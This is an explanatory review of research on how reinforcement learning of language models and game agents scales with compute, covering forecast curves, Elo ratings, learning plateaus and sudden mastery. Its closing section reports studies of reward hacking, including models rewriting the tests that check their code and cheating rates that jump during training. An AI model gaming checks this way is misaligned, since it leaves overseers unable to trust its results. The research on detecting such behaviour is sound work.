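The choice of test problems matters more. Khatri and colleagues measured pass rates on 1,000 problems held out at random from the 53,000-problem collection that supplied the training problems. Scores on a separate mathematics competition also rose steadily in the main runs. But in runs with small batches, scores on outside tests stalled early while the held-out pass rate kept improving. An accurate forecast of the held-out pass rate could therefore mislead someone who cares about performance on outside tests.

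The ceiling also depends on details that look trivial. Khatri and colleagues used one set of software to generate answers and another to train on them, and the two gave slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer reduced the mismatch, and this alone raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. Three repeats of an identical run differed by only about 0.015, so chance can't explain the change. Yet removing the same fix from the finished ScaleRL recipe made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although the fix did help Scout. The effect of a change depends on the rest of the recipe, so developers can't add up effects measured separately.

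### Which curve is the right one?

Other researchers have fitted RL runs with a simpler, log-linear law:

R(C) = R0 + b · log(C/Cref)

Under this law, each doubling of compute adds the same number of percentage points to the pass rate, without limit. R0 is the pass rate at a reference amount of compute, Cref, and b is the slope. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared this law with the sigmoid in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and another on mathematics plus some programming problems. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps and continued training to step 350, by which point the runs had used nearly twice as much compute.

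Both laws fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly, explaining more than 99 percent of the variation on average. This is expected, because the middle of a sigmoid is nearly straight on a logarithmic scale. On the illustrative curve above for 768 answers per step, the doublings just before and just after Cmid each add 9.0 percentage points. A log-linear law fitted to that stretch would forecast another 9.0 points for each of the next two doublings, whereas the sigmoid gives 4.5 and then 1.5.

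After step 200, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear forecast, while the model trained on both subjects levelled off and the sigmoid forecast was more accurate. The quality of the early fit did not indicate which would happen, so it is hard to know which law to use when forecasting before a run starts to flatten.

Forecasts for mathematics benchmarks, and for the average over all benchmarks, were reliable up to about twice the compute. Forecasts for programming and planning were wrong more often, and single benchmarks were noisier than the average. This test was harder than Khatri and colleagues' because the benchmarks didn't come from the same collection as the training problems.

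Cheng, Huang and colleagues also offer a theory of why these simple curves fit. They treat answering as two steps, picking a strategy and carrying it out. Once the model can carry out the good strategies, it improves further by picking them more often. For a simplified case with one training problem, they prove that both laws approximate this process over a limited range. The error stays below 1 percent while the chance of picking a good strategy changes by up to 30 percentage points. The theory gives a reason to expect smooth curves over short ranges, but it doesn't indicate which law fits better over long ones.

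### Do small models predict large ones?

In pretraining, the most useful forecasts go from small models to large ones. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tried to do the same for RL. They trained models from the Qwen2.5 family, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. For their measure of loss, L, they took the share of test problems that a model got wrong, and they fitted

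log L = −k(N) · log C + E(N)

where N is the number of parameters. Each tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the failure rate by 10^(−k). If k were 0.1, for example, a failure rate of 60 percent would fall to 48 percent and then to 38. The learning efficiency k rises with model size but approaches a limit:

k(N) = Kmax / (1 + N0/N)

A model with N0 parameters has half of the maximum efficiency, Kmax.

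Tan and colleagues fitted the formula for k to models with up to 32 billion parameters, and it accurately predicted the efficiency of the 72-billion-parameter model. They also used the early part of individual runs to forecast the later part. The same formulas fitted the Llama 3 family, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, although those models scored lower than Qwen models of similar size.

This comes closer to a pretraining-style forecast than extending a single run does, but it has two problems. There is a formula for the slope of the larger model's line, k, but not for its height, E(N), so a forecaster would have to find the height another way. A straight line in these terms also implies that the failure rate keeps falling towards zero, and the same implication made the power law inaccurate in the 100,000 GPU-hour run. The line may be accurate only while a model is still improving quickly.

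Training on mathematics improved scores on both easy and hard mathematics tests but hardly changed scores in programming and science. On a set of logic puzzles, the larger models got worse. Tan and colleagues add that the constants depend on the test, so they are not general properties of a model.

### How much depends on the way developers spend the compute?

Two RL runs can use the same compute in very different ways. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, divide it into three factors:

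C = problems per step × attempts per problem × number of steps

The experiments used about 120,000 GPU-hours and three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The best number of attempts per problem rose with the compute budget and then levelled off, again along a sigmoid. On fairly easy problems, which the starting model solved 30 to 60 percent of the time, 512 attempts eventually worked best, and going up to 2,048 did not help further.

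Results were less regular on hard problems, which the starting model solved at most 6 percent of the time. With the total number of answers per step fixed, the best number of attempts per problem no longer rose or fell steadily as training went on. Encouraging varied output and penalising drift from the original model kept training stable on the easy problems but made it unstable on the hard ones.

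The general pattern held for other models and problem sets, but the best settings changed. With 500 training problems instead of 6,000, 256 attempts worked better than 512. The curves are also smooth partly because *IsoCompute Playbook* fits them only to the points at which a run reached a new best score. This is a sensible way to find the best result for a given budget, but it removes the dips. As with pretraining, the smooth curve describes well-tuned runs.

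### Does the same hold for agents?

Compute predicts results even less well in agentic RL, which trains a model to carry out tasks over many steps, for example by running code, searching the web or operating an app. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter model twice with the same compute and number of tokens. The runs differed only in how they divided the data between environments, tasks and repeated attempts, and in how often the model received rewards. Their success rates ended up 14 percentage points apart, so no curve with compute as its only input could fit both.

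He and colleagues therefore fitted a separate power law to each kind of data, defining loss as −ln p, where p is the success rate. For mathematics with a programming tool, the exponents were 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for repeated attempts. So doubling the number of environments removes about 25 percent of the loss that adding environments can remove. The corresponding figures are about 16 percent for tasks and 7 percent for attempts.

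These laws also interact. With few environments, adding tasks brought almost no improvement, so a forecaster who had seen only those runs would conclude that more tasks are useless. He and colleagues found the same order in all 21 combinations of model, training method and subject they tried, with environments first, tasks second and repeated attempts last. The exponents varied between settings, and the researchers claim only the order as a general result.

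Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, reached a similar conclusion from 849 models trained at Apple. They fitted a law that uses the amount and make-up of artificial training environments to predict how well tool-using agents generalise. As the amount of data grew, adding more varied tools and databases helped more than adding tasks. Regular curves therefore exist for agents, but a developer has to know which inputs to measure, and the range of environments is hard to express as a single number.

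### Can anyone predict the ceiling before training?

The RL curves weaken the case for expecting RL to be erratic. An RL run lacks pretraining's fixed data and signal at every token, yet its average pass rate often rises smoothly. But this new evidence comes from RL itself, and it does not show that RL progress could have been predicted from pretraining curves. It supports prediction within one run, on fixed tasks and with a recipe already known to be stable. To forecast the next model, a developer would also want to know A, the pass rate at which the fitted curve levels off, before paying for the run. Khatri and colleagues left laws that cover pretraining compute, model size and RL data to future work.

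Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, have since supplied a small version of such a law, using chess. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human games. They then trained models of four of these sizes on written-out lines of play and used RL on chess puzzles, with a reward only if every move was right. Across 36 combinations of model and pretraining length, they fitted

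R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log C − log Cref)

where L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C the RL compute. The first term gives the score at a reference amount of RL, and the second gives the rate of improvement.

Models with lower pretraining loss generally scored higher after RL, and when RL compute was high, ranking the models by loss gave almost exactly the same order as ranking them by score. To test the law, Shen and colleagues left out each model size in turn, refitted everything and forecast the missing runs. The typical error was 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points for the three smaller sizes and 4.8 points for the largest, 680 million parameters, which was the only case that required forecasting a bigger model from smaller ones.

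They could estimate the ceiling, A, only for the 20-million-parameter models, because the others had not trained long enough to level off. Across ten such runs with the same recipe and puzzles but different amounts of pretraining, A ranged from 0.12 to 0.47, and a straight line based on pretraining loss explained 90 percent of the variation. That fit is weaker evidence of predictability than a successful forecast of an unseen run would be. The results were broadly similar for a 1-billion-parameter language model that the group trained on mathematics, with longer pretraining leading to a higher score after RL and faster improvement.

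This is the best evidence so far that pretraining loss can help predict RL results. But Shen and colleagues also needed dozens of RL runs to learn how a given loss translates into a puzzle score, and the translation applies to those puzzles and that recipe.

Several other findings tie the ceiling to the model that enters RL. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) compared models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on travel planning. The larger models learned faster and reached higher ceilings, but how much they gained depended on the design of the reward. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) treats the ceiling as a function of how much training on worked solutions came before RL. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) suggests an early test that takes little compute, because models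 that solved more problems within several attempts before RL generally also solved more afterwards.

Forecasts for single problems are much less accurate. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) examined 18 training runs, most of them by outside groups, on two 1.5-billion-parameter models, focusing on competition problems that the models rarely solved at first. Runs that started from the same model tended to improve on the same problems. But signals available before training, such as how often the model already solved a problem, accounted for only 30 percent of the predictable variation in gains for one model and 24 percent for the other. They accounted for more than half of the variation in final pass rates, which are easier to predict because they include what the model could already do.

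The gains from RL on one copy of the model predicted the gains from a new run better than any of these signals did. This method works only if somebody has already trained the same starting model with RL, because gains on the two starting models were only weakly related, with a correlation of 0.25. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes earlier experiments with similar findings, in which the same RL method had different results depending on what the model had learned in pretraining. Developers therefore have the least evidence for forecasting RL gains on a new base model, which is where they most need a forecast.

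None of these studies gives a formula for A on a new set of tasks or with a new recipe. Even within a single run, constants fitted to one subject don't apply to another. When Khatri and colleagues trained one model on mathematics and programming together, both curves were smooth, but the exponent B was 2.05 for mathematics and 1.09 for programming. A developer who changes the tasks or the recipe therefore has to start a new run and wait for its curve to bend before estimating the ceiling. In the run with 2,048 answers per step, reaching half of the gain took almost 11,000 GPU-hours.

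## Do agents trained in games and simulations scale predictably?

In several games, agents improve predictably with compute if researchers measure how often they beat one another. Their raw scores are much less regular, and in a few games the trend has even reversed. Because these agents start from random parameters, the experiments show how RL behaves without pretraining. Language models are already competent when RL begins, so their smooth RL curves could be partly due to pretraining.

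### Elo ratings in board games

Much of this work uses Elo, a rating system from chess. If two players have ratings r_i and r_j, the first player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A player who is 100 points ahead should score 64 percent, and one who is 400 points ahead should score 91 percent.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 models to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The models learned with AlphaZero, a DeepMind method in which a neural network guides a search through possible moves and trains on games against itself. As training compute increased, the best rating on each board size, from 3×3 to 9×9, stayed flat at first, then rose by about 500 points per tenfold increase, and levelled off at perfect play. Each step up in board size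 multiplied the compute needed to start improving on random play by four, and the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

Results from small boards therefore predicted results on larger ones. Someone who trained only on a large board and stopped early would have seen no progress, but the small-board results indicated where the flat stretch would end. Jones had wondered whether performance would spike, which might mark a key insight, but found no spikes. Hex has very simple rules, though, and Jones warned that other games might differ.

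*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) found similar straight lines for Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five pieces on a board with rotating quarters. In both games, ratings rose by about 220 points for each tenfold increase in compute until the agents approached perfect play.

A straight Elo line doesn't require clever learning, however. If two players draw random numbers and the highest number wins, a player who draws n numbers against an opponent's m wins with probability n/(n + m), because each number is equally likely to be the highest. Ten times as many draws gives a 91 percent chance of winning, which is a lead of 400 Elo points. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Agents Slow Down* that the best of many independent attempts at a task always gains exactly 400 points per tenfold increase in attempts,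 if the scores come from a continuous distribution. Jones noticed the resemblance to Hex, where an agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time, as a player with twice as many draws would. A smooth Elo curve is therefore weak evidence about how an agent learns.

### Uneven rewards and intrinsic performance

Outside two-player games, researchers usually measure an agent by its mean return, the average total reward it collects in an episode. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, explain that mean return need not rise smoothly, because the shape of its curve depends on how the game's designers award points. In StarPilot, a shooting game, an agent gets 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 more for reaching the end of the level. It needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but little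 more skill to average 15 or 20.

Hilton and colleagues replaced return with intrinsic performance, the smallest amount of compute that any model in the same family needs to reach a given return. If the least compute needed to average 15 points is 10^16 FLOPs, then every agent that averages 15 points has an intrinsic performance of 10^16, however it was trained. On a plot of intrinsic performance against training compute, the most compute-efficient agents lie on a straight line by definition, because their intrinsic performance equals the compute used to train them.

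The definition still left something to discover. Away from that line, intrinsic performance I followed

I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

where N is the number of parameters, E is the number of interactions with the game, and the other letters are fitted constants. This has nearly the same form as a scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to language models, and it held in several video games after an initial period of training. It helps a developer decide how large a model to train on a given budget. But it can't predict the score that a larger budget will buy, because nobody knows which return corresponds to 10^17 FLOPs until someone has trained an agent with that much compute.

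In *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025) predicted how much data and compute an agent would need to reach a chosen return in simulated control tasks. They avoided the same problem in a different way, by extrapolating to larger budgets instead of higher returns, since return "can be arbitrary and non-smooth".

### A forecast at a hundred times the compute

In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most thorough test so far of whether small RL runs from scratch can predict large ones. They used StarPilot and Craftax, in the second of which an agent fights enemies and descends through a series of levels. Both games generate new levels automatically. They used a standard learning method called actor-critic, which trains a network both to choose actions and to estimate future reward.

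Neither game has an opponent, so the researchers set up contests by running every trained agent on the same 1,024 held-out instances of each game. For each pair of agents, the one with the higher return on an instance won that instance, and ties counted as half a win. The researchers then converted the win rates to Elo ratings, with an agent that acts at random fixed at zero.

They then trained networks of different sizes at five compute budgets from 10^15 to 10^17 FLOPs, repeating each configuration ten times, and estimated the best rating at each budget. A straight line against the logarithm of compute fitted these ratings well. Each tenfold increase in compute added 241 points in StarPilot and 224 in Craftax. The table compares the line's forecasts for larger budgets with the actual results.

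| Game | Compute (FLOPs) | Forecast Elo | Actual Elo | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 10^18 | 1,151.5 | 1,110.7 | +40.8 |
| StarPilot | 10^19 | 1,392.5 | 1,312.3 | +80.2 |
| Craftax | 10^18 | 2,043.0 | 2,087.5 | −44.5 |
| Craftax | 10^19 | 2,266.8 | 2,185.9 | +80.9 |

Mean return did much worse. In StarPilot a line fitted the smaller runs well but extrapolated poorly. In Craftax a line didn't even fit the smaller runs, and the error at 10^18 FLOPs was very large.

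The Elo forecasts are impressive by the standards of RL. They extend to a hundred times the compute of the largest run in the fit, whereas most forecasts for language models in RL have covered only a doubling or tripling of compute. They also came from separate small runs, as OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss did. The errors at 10^19 FLOPs are moderate. An agent with the forecast rating would be expected to beat the real one about 61 percent of the time.

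But both errors at 10^19 are in the same direction, and the Craftax result suggests that the line may be bending. With the network size set by the scaling law at each budget, the Craftax rating rose by only 123 points between 10^18 and 10^19 FLOPs, a little over half of what the line implied. The StarPilot rating rose by 210. The researchers tried only one network size per game at the largest budget, so poor settings could explain part of the shortfall. Even the largest runs were small by the standards of language models, using about a sixty-thousandth of Chinchilla's training compute.

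### Why a smaller network overtook a larger one

Zheng and colleagues also found a reversal in Craftax, mostly at budgets below the range they used for the Elo forecast. The larger of two networks did better at 10^14 FLOPs, worse at 3 × 10^14, and better again at 10^15. Anyone who had seen only the first two results would have wrongly expected smaller networks to keep winning as compute grew.

The researchers' explanation, which they call a conjecture, depends on the rules of the game. On most levels, an agent must defeat at least eight enemies to unlock the door to the next. On the first level the door is always open, but it is in the middle of a mountain, surrounded by stone. Fighting is easier to learn than reaching the door, so agents learn to fight first. Later they discover that going through the door into the dungeon brings more reward, and they stop fighting. Because they replace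 one skill with another, they don't need a larger network to hold both. A smaller network takes less compute to train on each frame, so it can be trained on more frames with the same compute and makes the switch sooner. The agents' success rates at fighting and at entering the dungeon changed in the way this explanation predicts.

They connect the reversal to ray interference, a problem in RL that Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) identified in *Ray Interference*. It requires two conditions. Learning one part of a task must make the agent worse at another, as can happen when both use the same parameters, and the agent must learn more slowly from the parts it does badly. The second condition is common in RL because an agent that rarely succeeds at something has few successes to learn from.

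Schaul and colleagues worked this out exactly for a toy problem in which an agent must choose the right action in each of two situations. If J is its chance of choosing correctly in one of them, the learning signal for that situation is proportional to J(1 − J) in RL, but to 1 − J in supervised learning, where the agent is told the right answer. When J is 0.01, the RL signal is a hundred times weaker than the supervised one. An RL agent can therefore master one situation while getting worse at the other, then plateau for a long time before recovering. Supervised learning had no plateaus, even though it used the same shared parameters. In a version with eight situations, RL went through several plateaus whose lengths grew exponentially.

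This supports the claim that smoothness depends partly on features of pretraining that RL lacks. It may also help explain why RL on language models looks fairly regular. A pretrained model often has a reasonable chance of solving a problem before RL begins, so it can avoid the region where J is close to zero. If so, RL that teaches skills far beyond what the pretrained model can do might look more like RL in Craftax.

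Larger networks have also played some board games worse than smaller ones. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained agents on Checkers and on Oware, a game of capturing seeds. Ratings rose steadily with network size up to a point and then fell. Players in both games remove pieces until few are left, so the same simple endings come up often. The largest Oware networks became better at these endings but forgot what they had learned about openings, which matter more for winning.

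The smooth curves in Connect Four and Pentago have a related explanation. Position frequencies in these games follow a power law, and agents learn the common positions best. Michaud and colleagues' quantization model requires this kind of distribution to produce smooth scaling, and here it arises from the way possible games branch, without any human text. Whether RL scales smoothly may therefore depend on the structure of the task. The explanation for Oware is still incomplete, since removing late positions from the training data did not fix the problem.

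Simulated robots are a different kind of exception. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) made networks deeper and measured how long each robot stayed near its goal. Performance often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising gradually. A humanoid with a 4-layer network fell or threw itself towards the goal, while one with 16 layers walked upright. In a maze with a wall in the way, a 64-layer network could not reliably get past the wall, but a 256-layer network learned to vault over it. The robots gained new behaviours, even though a different metric might show the scores rising more smoothly.

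Zheng and colleagues see the Craftax reversal as a reason to doubt that one scaling law covers all RL environments. The result depends on how a game's rules and rewards interact with the learning method, and they tested only one method. A developer who has found a good scaling law for one environment would therefore need new evidence before using it in another.

### What an Elo rating leaves out

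The smooth curves in StarPilot and Craftax appeared only after the metric changed from reward to a single-player version of Elo, which ignores the size of each win. An agent that scores 20 against 19 gets the same credit as one that scores 60 against 19. This removes the uneven jumps in reward, along with information about what the agent achieved. A gain of 224 points means that the new agent should beat the old one on about 78 percent of instances, but it doesn't show whether the agent learned to enter the dungeon or only became slightly better at fighting. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that forecasts based on this metric may be less informative where the rewards themselves matter.

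A single rating can also hide many changes that happen together. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested whether they could read human chess concepts from the network at different stages of training. Many concepts emerged at about the same point early on, when the network's choice of moves was also changing rapidly. Others, such as king safety, became important to its judgement of positions only later.

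Elo also assumes that strength lies on a single scale. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives an example in which agent A beats B 55 percent of the time, B beats C 52 percent, and A beats C 90 percent. Ratings that matched the first two results would imply that A beats C only 57 percent of the time. Adding near-copies of an agent to the league can make such errors worse.

### Is pretraining loss any less arbitrary?

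A defender of the RL curves can reply that pretraining loss is also a chosen metric. A different metric, such as how often the model's first guess was right, would have changed the curve's shape, as in the dispute over emergent abilities. Loss isn't always the smoother measure. When Neumann and Gros tested their Connect Four agents against a perfect solver, the error in judging positions fell and then rose as networks grew, even though playing strength followed a power law.

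Even the apparent speed of progress depends on the scale used to measure it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that a straight line in Elo against the logarithm of compute is a power law in playing strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of winning. At the slope Jones measured in Hex, a hundredfold increase in compute adds 1,000 Elo points, which multiplies playing strength by about 316.

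The reply is right that smoothness always depends on a metric, but loss has two advantages. Pretraining directly minimises it, and a model's loss on a given text doesn't depend on which other models are in the comparison. Elo has neither property in StarPilot or Craftax. However, the line fitted to Elo also gave fairly good forecasts for much larger runs, so the choice of Elo did more than make past results look tidy.

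Forecasters who predict the loss or the rating must still translate it into particular abilities. They must do the same with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which treats benchmarks much as Elo treats opponents.

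## Can abilities or behaviours appear suddenly during reinforcement learning?

Abilities and behaviours can appear suddenly during reinforcement learning (RL), at least in controlled experiments. Some language models have gone hundreds of RL training steps with almost no success at a task and then mastered it quickly. Others have gone from almost never cheating to cheating on most attempts within a few dozen steps. A model learns through RL only from problems on which some of its attempts succeed, so a small improvement in the starting model can determine whether training produces any progress.

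### The sparse-reward threshold

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each problem, as in many of the runs described above, and needs at least one success to learn from it. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^16

When p is 0.01 percent, only about 0.16 percent of groups contain a success, compared with about 15 percent when p is 1 percent. With 48 problems in each training step, a model with the lower success rate gets a useful problem about once every 13 steps, while a model with the higher rate gets about seven in every step.

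Better pretraining could gradually raise p from 0.01 percent to 1 percent. An ordinary test with one attempt per problem would barely detect the change, because both models would score close to zero. But the weaker model would learn almost nothing from RL, while the stronger one would learn a good deal, so a smooth gain in the base model can make RL start to work.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives an equation for the speed of learning under GRPO. With a checker that makes no mistakes, it amounts to

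ds/dt = η · [s(1 − s)]^(3/2)

where s is the success rate, t is training time and η is a constant. Learning is about a thousand times faster at a success rate of 1 percent than at 0.01 percent. A model that starts at 0.01 percent would spend about 82 percent of the time it needs to reach 99 percent still below 1 percent. On a chart, this looks like a long plateau and then a sudden climb, although nothing in the equation jumps.

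Developers can lower the threshold by giving the model more attempts or adding easier problems. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), the standard methods failed to improve a starting model that never succeeded, but mixing in easier examples allowed it to start learning.

### Does RL add abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

If RL needs occasional successes, perhaps it can only teach a model to do things it could already do now and then. Researchers study this with Pass@N, the share of problems a model solves at least once in N attempts.

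*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9 percent more problems than its RL version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

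Suppose, for example, that the starting model has a 1 percent chance of solving each of 100 problems on any one attempt, so its Pass@1 is 1 percent and its Pass@1024 is almost 100 percent. After RL, it always solves 60 of the problems and never solves the other 40, so both figures are 60 percent. The model has become much more useful, but it can solve fewer problems.

Lucky guesses could explain some of the starting models' successes in mathematics, so Yue and colleagues read the models' reasoning on problems they rarely solved. On a set of school mathematics problems, the starting model solved 25 in less than 5 percent of its attempts at each. For 24 of them, at least one correct answer rested on valid reasoning. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RL methods mostly help a model find solutions it could already produce.

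Other researchers disagree. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues found in their ProRL project that prolonged RL extended what a model could do on tasks it had initially done badly, such as two-dimensional puzzles made of letters.

In October 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues found both patterns in the same models. After RL on mathematics, Pass@1024 on mathematics benchmarks often fell even though Pass@1 rose. On a task called BoxNet, which the starting model very rarely solved, the same training raised Pass@1 from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and Pass@1024 from 34 to 51 percent. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the mathematics training data reversed the direction of the change in Pass@1024 on a set of programming contests.

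Their explanation is that Pass@N depends mostly on problems that the model solves about once in N attempts. With 1,024 attempts, a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a problem if each attempt has a 0.01 percent chance of success, and a 64 percent chance if each has a 0.1 percent chance. RL can produce this improvement by making the model use a rare strategy more often. A higher Pass@1024 therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned a new strategy.

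Cheng and colleagues also looked at the strategies directly and found that 12.7 percent of the RL model's answers used an approach absent from the starting model's 16 answers to the same question. But 16 answers are a small sample. An approach that the starting model used 5 percent of the time would have a 44 percent chance of not appearing in them.

The dispute affects how developers should forecast the results of RL. If Yue and colleagues are right, a developer can sample the base model many times and treat its Pass@N as a rough limit on what RL will achieve. An ability that never appeared in those samples would be unlikely to appear later. If the ProRL result holds widely, this test could lead developers to wrongly rule out an ability, especially before a long RL run. RL raised Pass@1024 on BoxNet by half, which is evidence against using even the base model's Pass@1024 as a general limit.

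Heavy sampling is still more informative than a single attempt, but it takes a lot of compute. If a model succeeds in 0.01 percent of attempts, an evaluator needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success. It may also matter little in practice whether RL created an ability or found one the model already had, because a model that can do something dangerous nine times out of ten is very different from one that can do it once in a thousand attempts.

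### Long plateaus and sudden mastery

Sun and colleagues built a benchmark, DELTA, partly to test RL on problems that the starting model almost never solves. Some of its problems come from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for the game, so no model could have seen it in pretraining. In one family of problems, the model must write a program that accepts a robot only if its tape contains a particular sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of these problems even with 128 attempts at each.

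RL with an all-or-nothing reward made no progress. Next, the researchers gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. This helped at first, but progress stalled after about 100 steps with almost no fully correct programs. Finally, they started with partial credit and then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1 percent of the programs were fully correct. The success rate then rose sharply, and the trained model solved the whole family of problems.

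Sun and colleagues call this grokking, meaning sudden improvement after a long period without visible progress. They saw it again when they trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. On a mixture of six kinds of simulation, the success rate stayed near zero and then jumped to about 70 percent around step 200. The model also began to succeed 60 to 70 percent of the time on some combinations it had not practised, such as a moving container with gravity, so one jump can bring several related abilities.

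Reusing successful answers in training shortened the plateau in Manufactoria but slowed later progress. Showing the model which tests it had failed also shortened the plateau, but made training less stable. Training on other problems sometimes worked in place of the warm-up. Pattern-matching puzzles led to near-complete mastery of the colour-sequence problems, while equally hard puzzles about comparing numbers did not. On a harder family of Manufactoria problems, the model never produced a fully correct program, even with the warm-up.

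A later study explains when such plateaus should occur. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analysed a small transformer that must carry out L steps in the right order and gets a reward only if the final result is right. The strength of the learning signal is roughly proportional to

Δ^L · (1 − Δ)

where Δ is close to the probability of getting one step right. If Δ is 0.8, the signal is about 0.066 for a 5-step problem but only 0.000003 for a 50-step problem. If Δ rises to 0.95, the signal for the 50-step problem becomes more than a thousand times stronger. Short problems can supply the training that makes longer ones learnable.

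The factor Δ^L has the same form as p^L in the mirage argument about emergent abilities, where a better metric could reveal steady progress behind an apparent jump. But in RL, the all-or-nothing score is also the training signal, so the model may learn very little until it sometimes gets the whole answer right. In that case, there would be little hidden progress for a better metric to reveal.

Huang and colleagues tested the theory on multiplication, using 1,000 steps of RL. A model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to multiply three-digit or four-digit numbers with over 90 percent accuracy within 100 steps, but scored zero throughout when trained only on five-digit numbers. When they trained it on a mix of every length from three to nine digits, accuracy on each length rose sharply soon after accuracy on the previous one. When the mix contained only three, six and nine digits, the model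 went through a long plateau between lengths and never learned the nine-digit problems. A 4-billion-parameter model showed the same contrast between small and large gaps.

In these experiments, one condition for smooth RL progress is a range of problems without large gaps in difficulty. When this condition is met, a forecaster can watch progress on easier problems for signs that the model will soon solve harder ones. However, the number of digits is an unusually simple measure of difficulty. Huang and colleagues note that hard problems may also require rarer skills. The failure of the number-comparing puzzles also suggests that equal difficulty is not enough to make one task a step towards another.

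### Sudden and smooth cheating

RL can also reinforce unwanted behaviour. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task, for example by rewriting the tests that check its code. Two studies from 2022 reached different findings about how it develops. In one, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, researchers trained agents in simulated environments with nine flawed rewards. In five cases, the true reward, which measures success at the intended task, fell as agents became more capable. The change was abrupt in four of the five.

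By contrast, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found smooth curves. There, a language model was chasing the score of a second model that imitates human preferences, while a fixed "gold-standard" model provided the true score. For RL, the true score followed

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

where d measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point, and α and β are fitted constants. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, for instance, the true score rises to 1.36 when d is 2.7 and is back to zero when d is 7.4. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the same formula fitted methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

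The different kinds of reward may explain part of the contrast. A learned reward can be slightly wrong in many ways, and a model can exploit these errors gradually. A program that checks code often has a few loopholes, and an attempt either exploits one or fails to. The same threshold then applies to rare successful hacks as to rare correct answers.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a simple test of this. The AI company asked a 1-billion-parameter model to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. The table lists how often the model used each word before training and how long it had to train before the word appeared in half of its stories.

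| Rewarded word | Use before training | Steps to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Rare words took longer but followed the same kind of curve. In related runs, use of the word "silver" stayed near zero and then rose to about 50 percent within roughly 20 steps. The model adopted the word sooner when the official task was almost impossible than when it could still make steady progress. A forecaster would therefore need to know how hard the official task was, as well as how common the hack was at the start.

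Hacking develops in a less orderly way on real programming tasks. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models first tried to rewrite the test function and failed. Between about steps 10 and 25 they went back to solving the problems honestly, then returned to hacking with a method that worked. This pattern appeared in five runs of each of two models. Someone who inspected the models at step 20 could easily have concluded that the problem was going away.

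A low rate of hacking before RL is also weak evidence that a model won't hack later. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, gave models arithmetic puzzles in a format that let them alter the puzzle or its test. Only two of eight models learned to cheat through RL alone. The researchers then trained models, before RL, on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, 1.2 percent of which happened to contain cheating. These models still almost never cheated when RL began, but two of them reached cheating rates of 80 to 90 percent during RL. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, stayed near zero.

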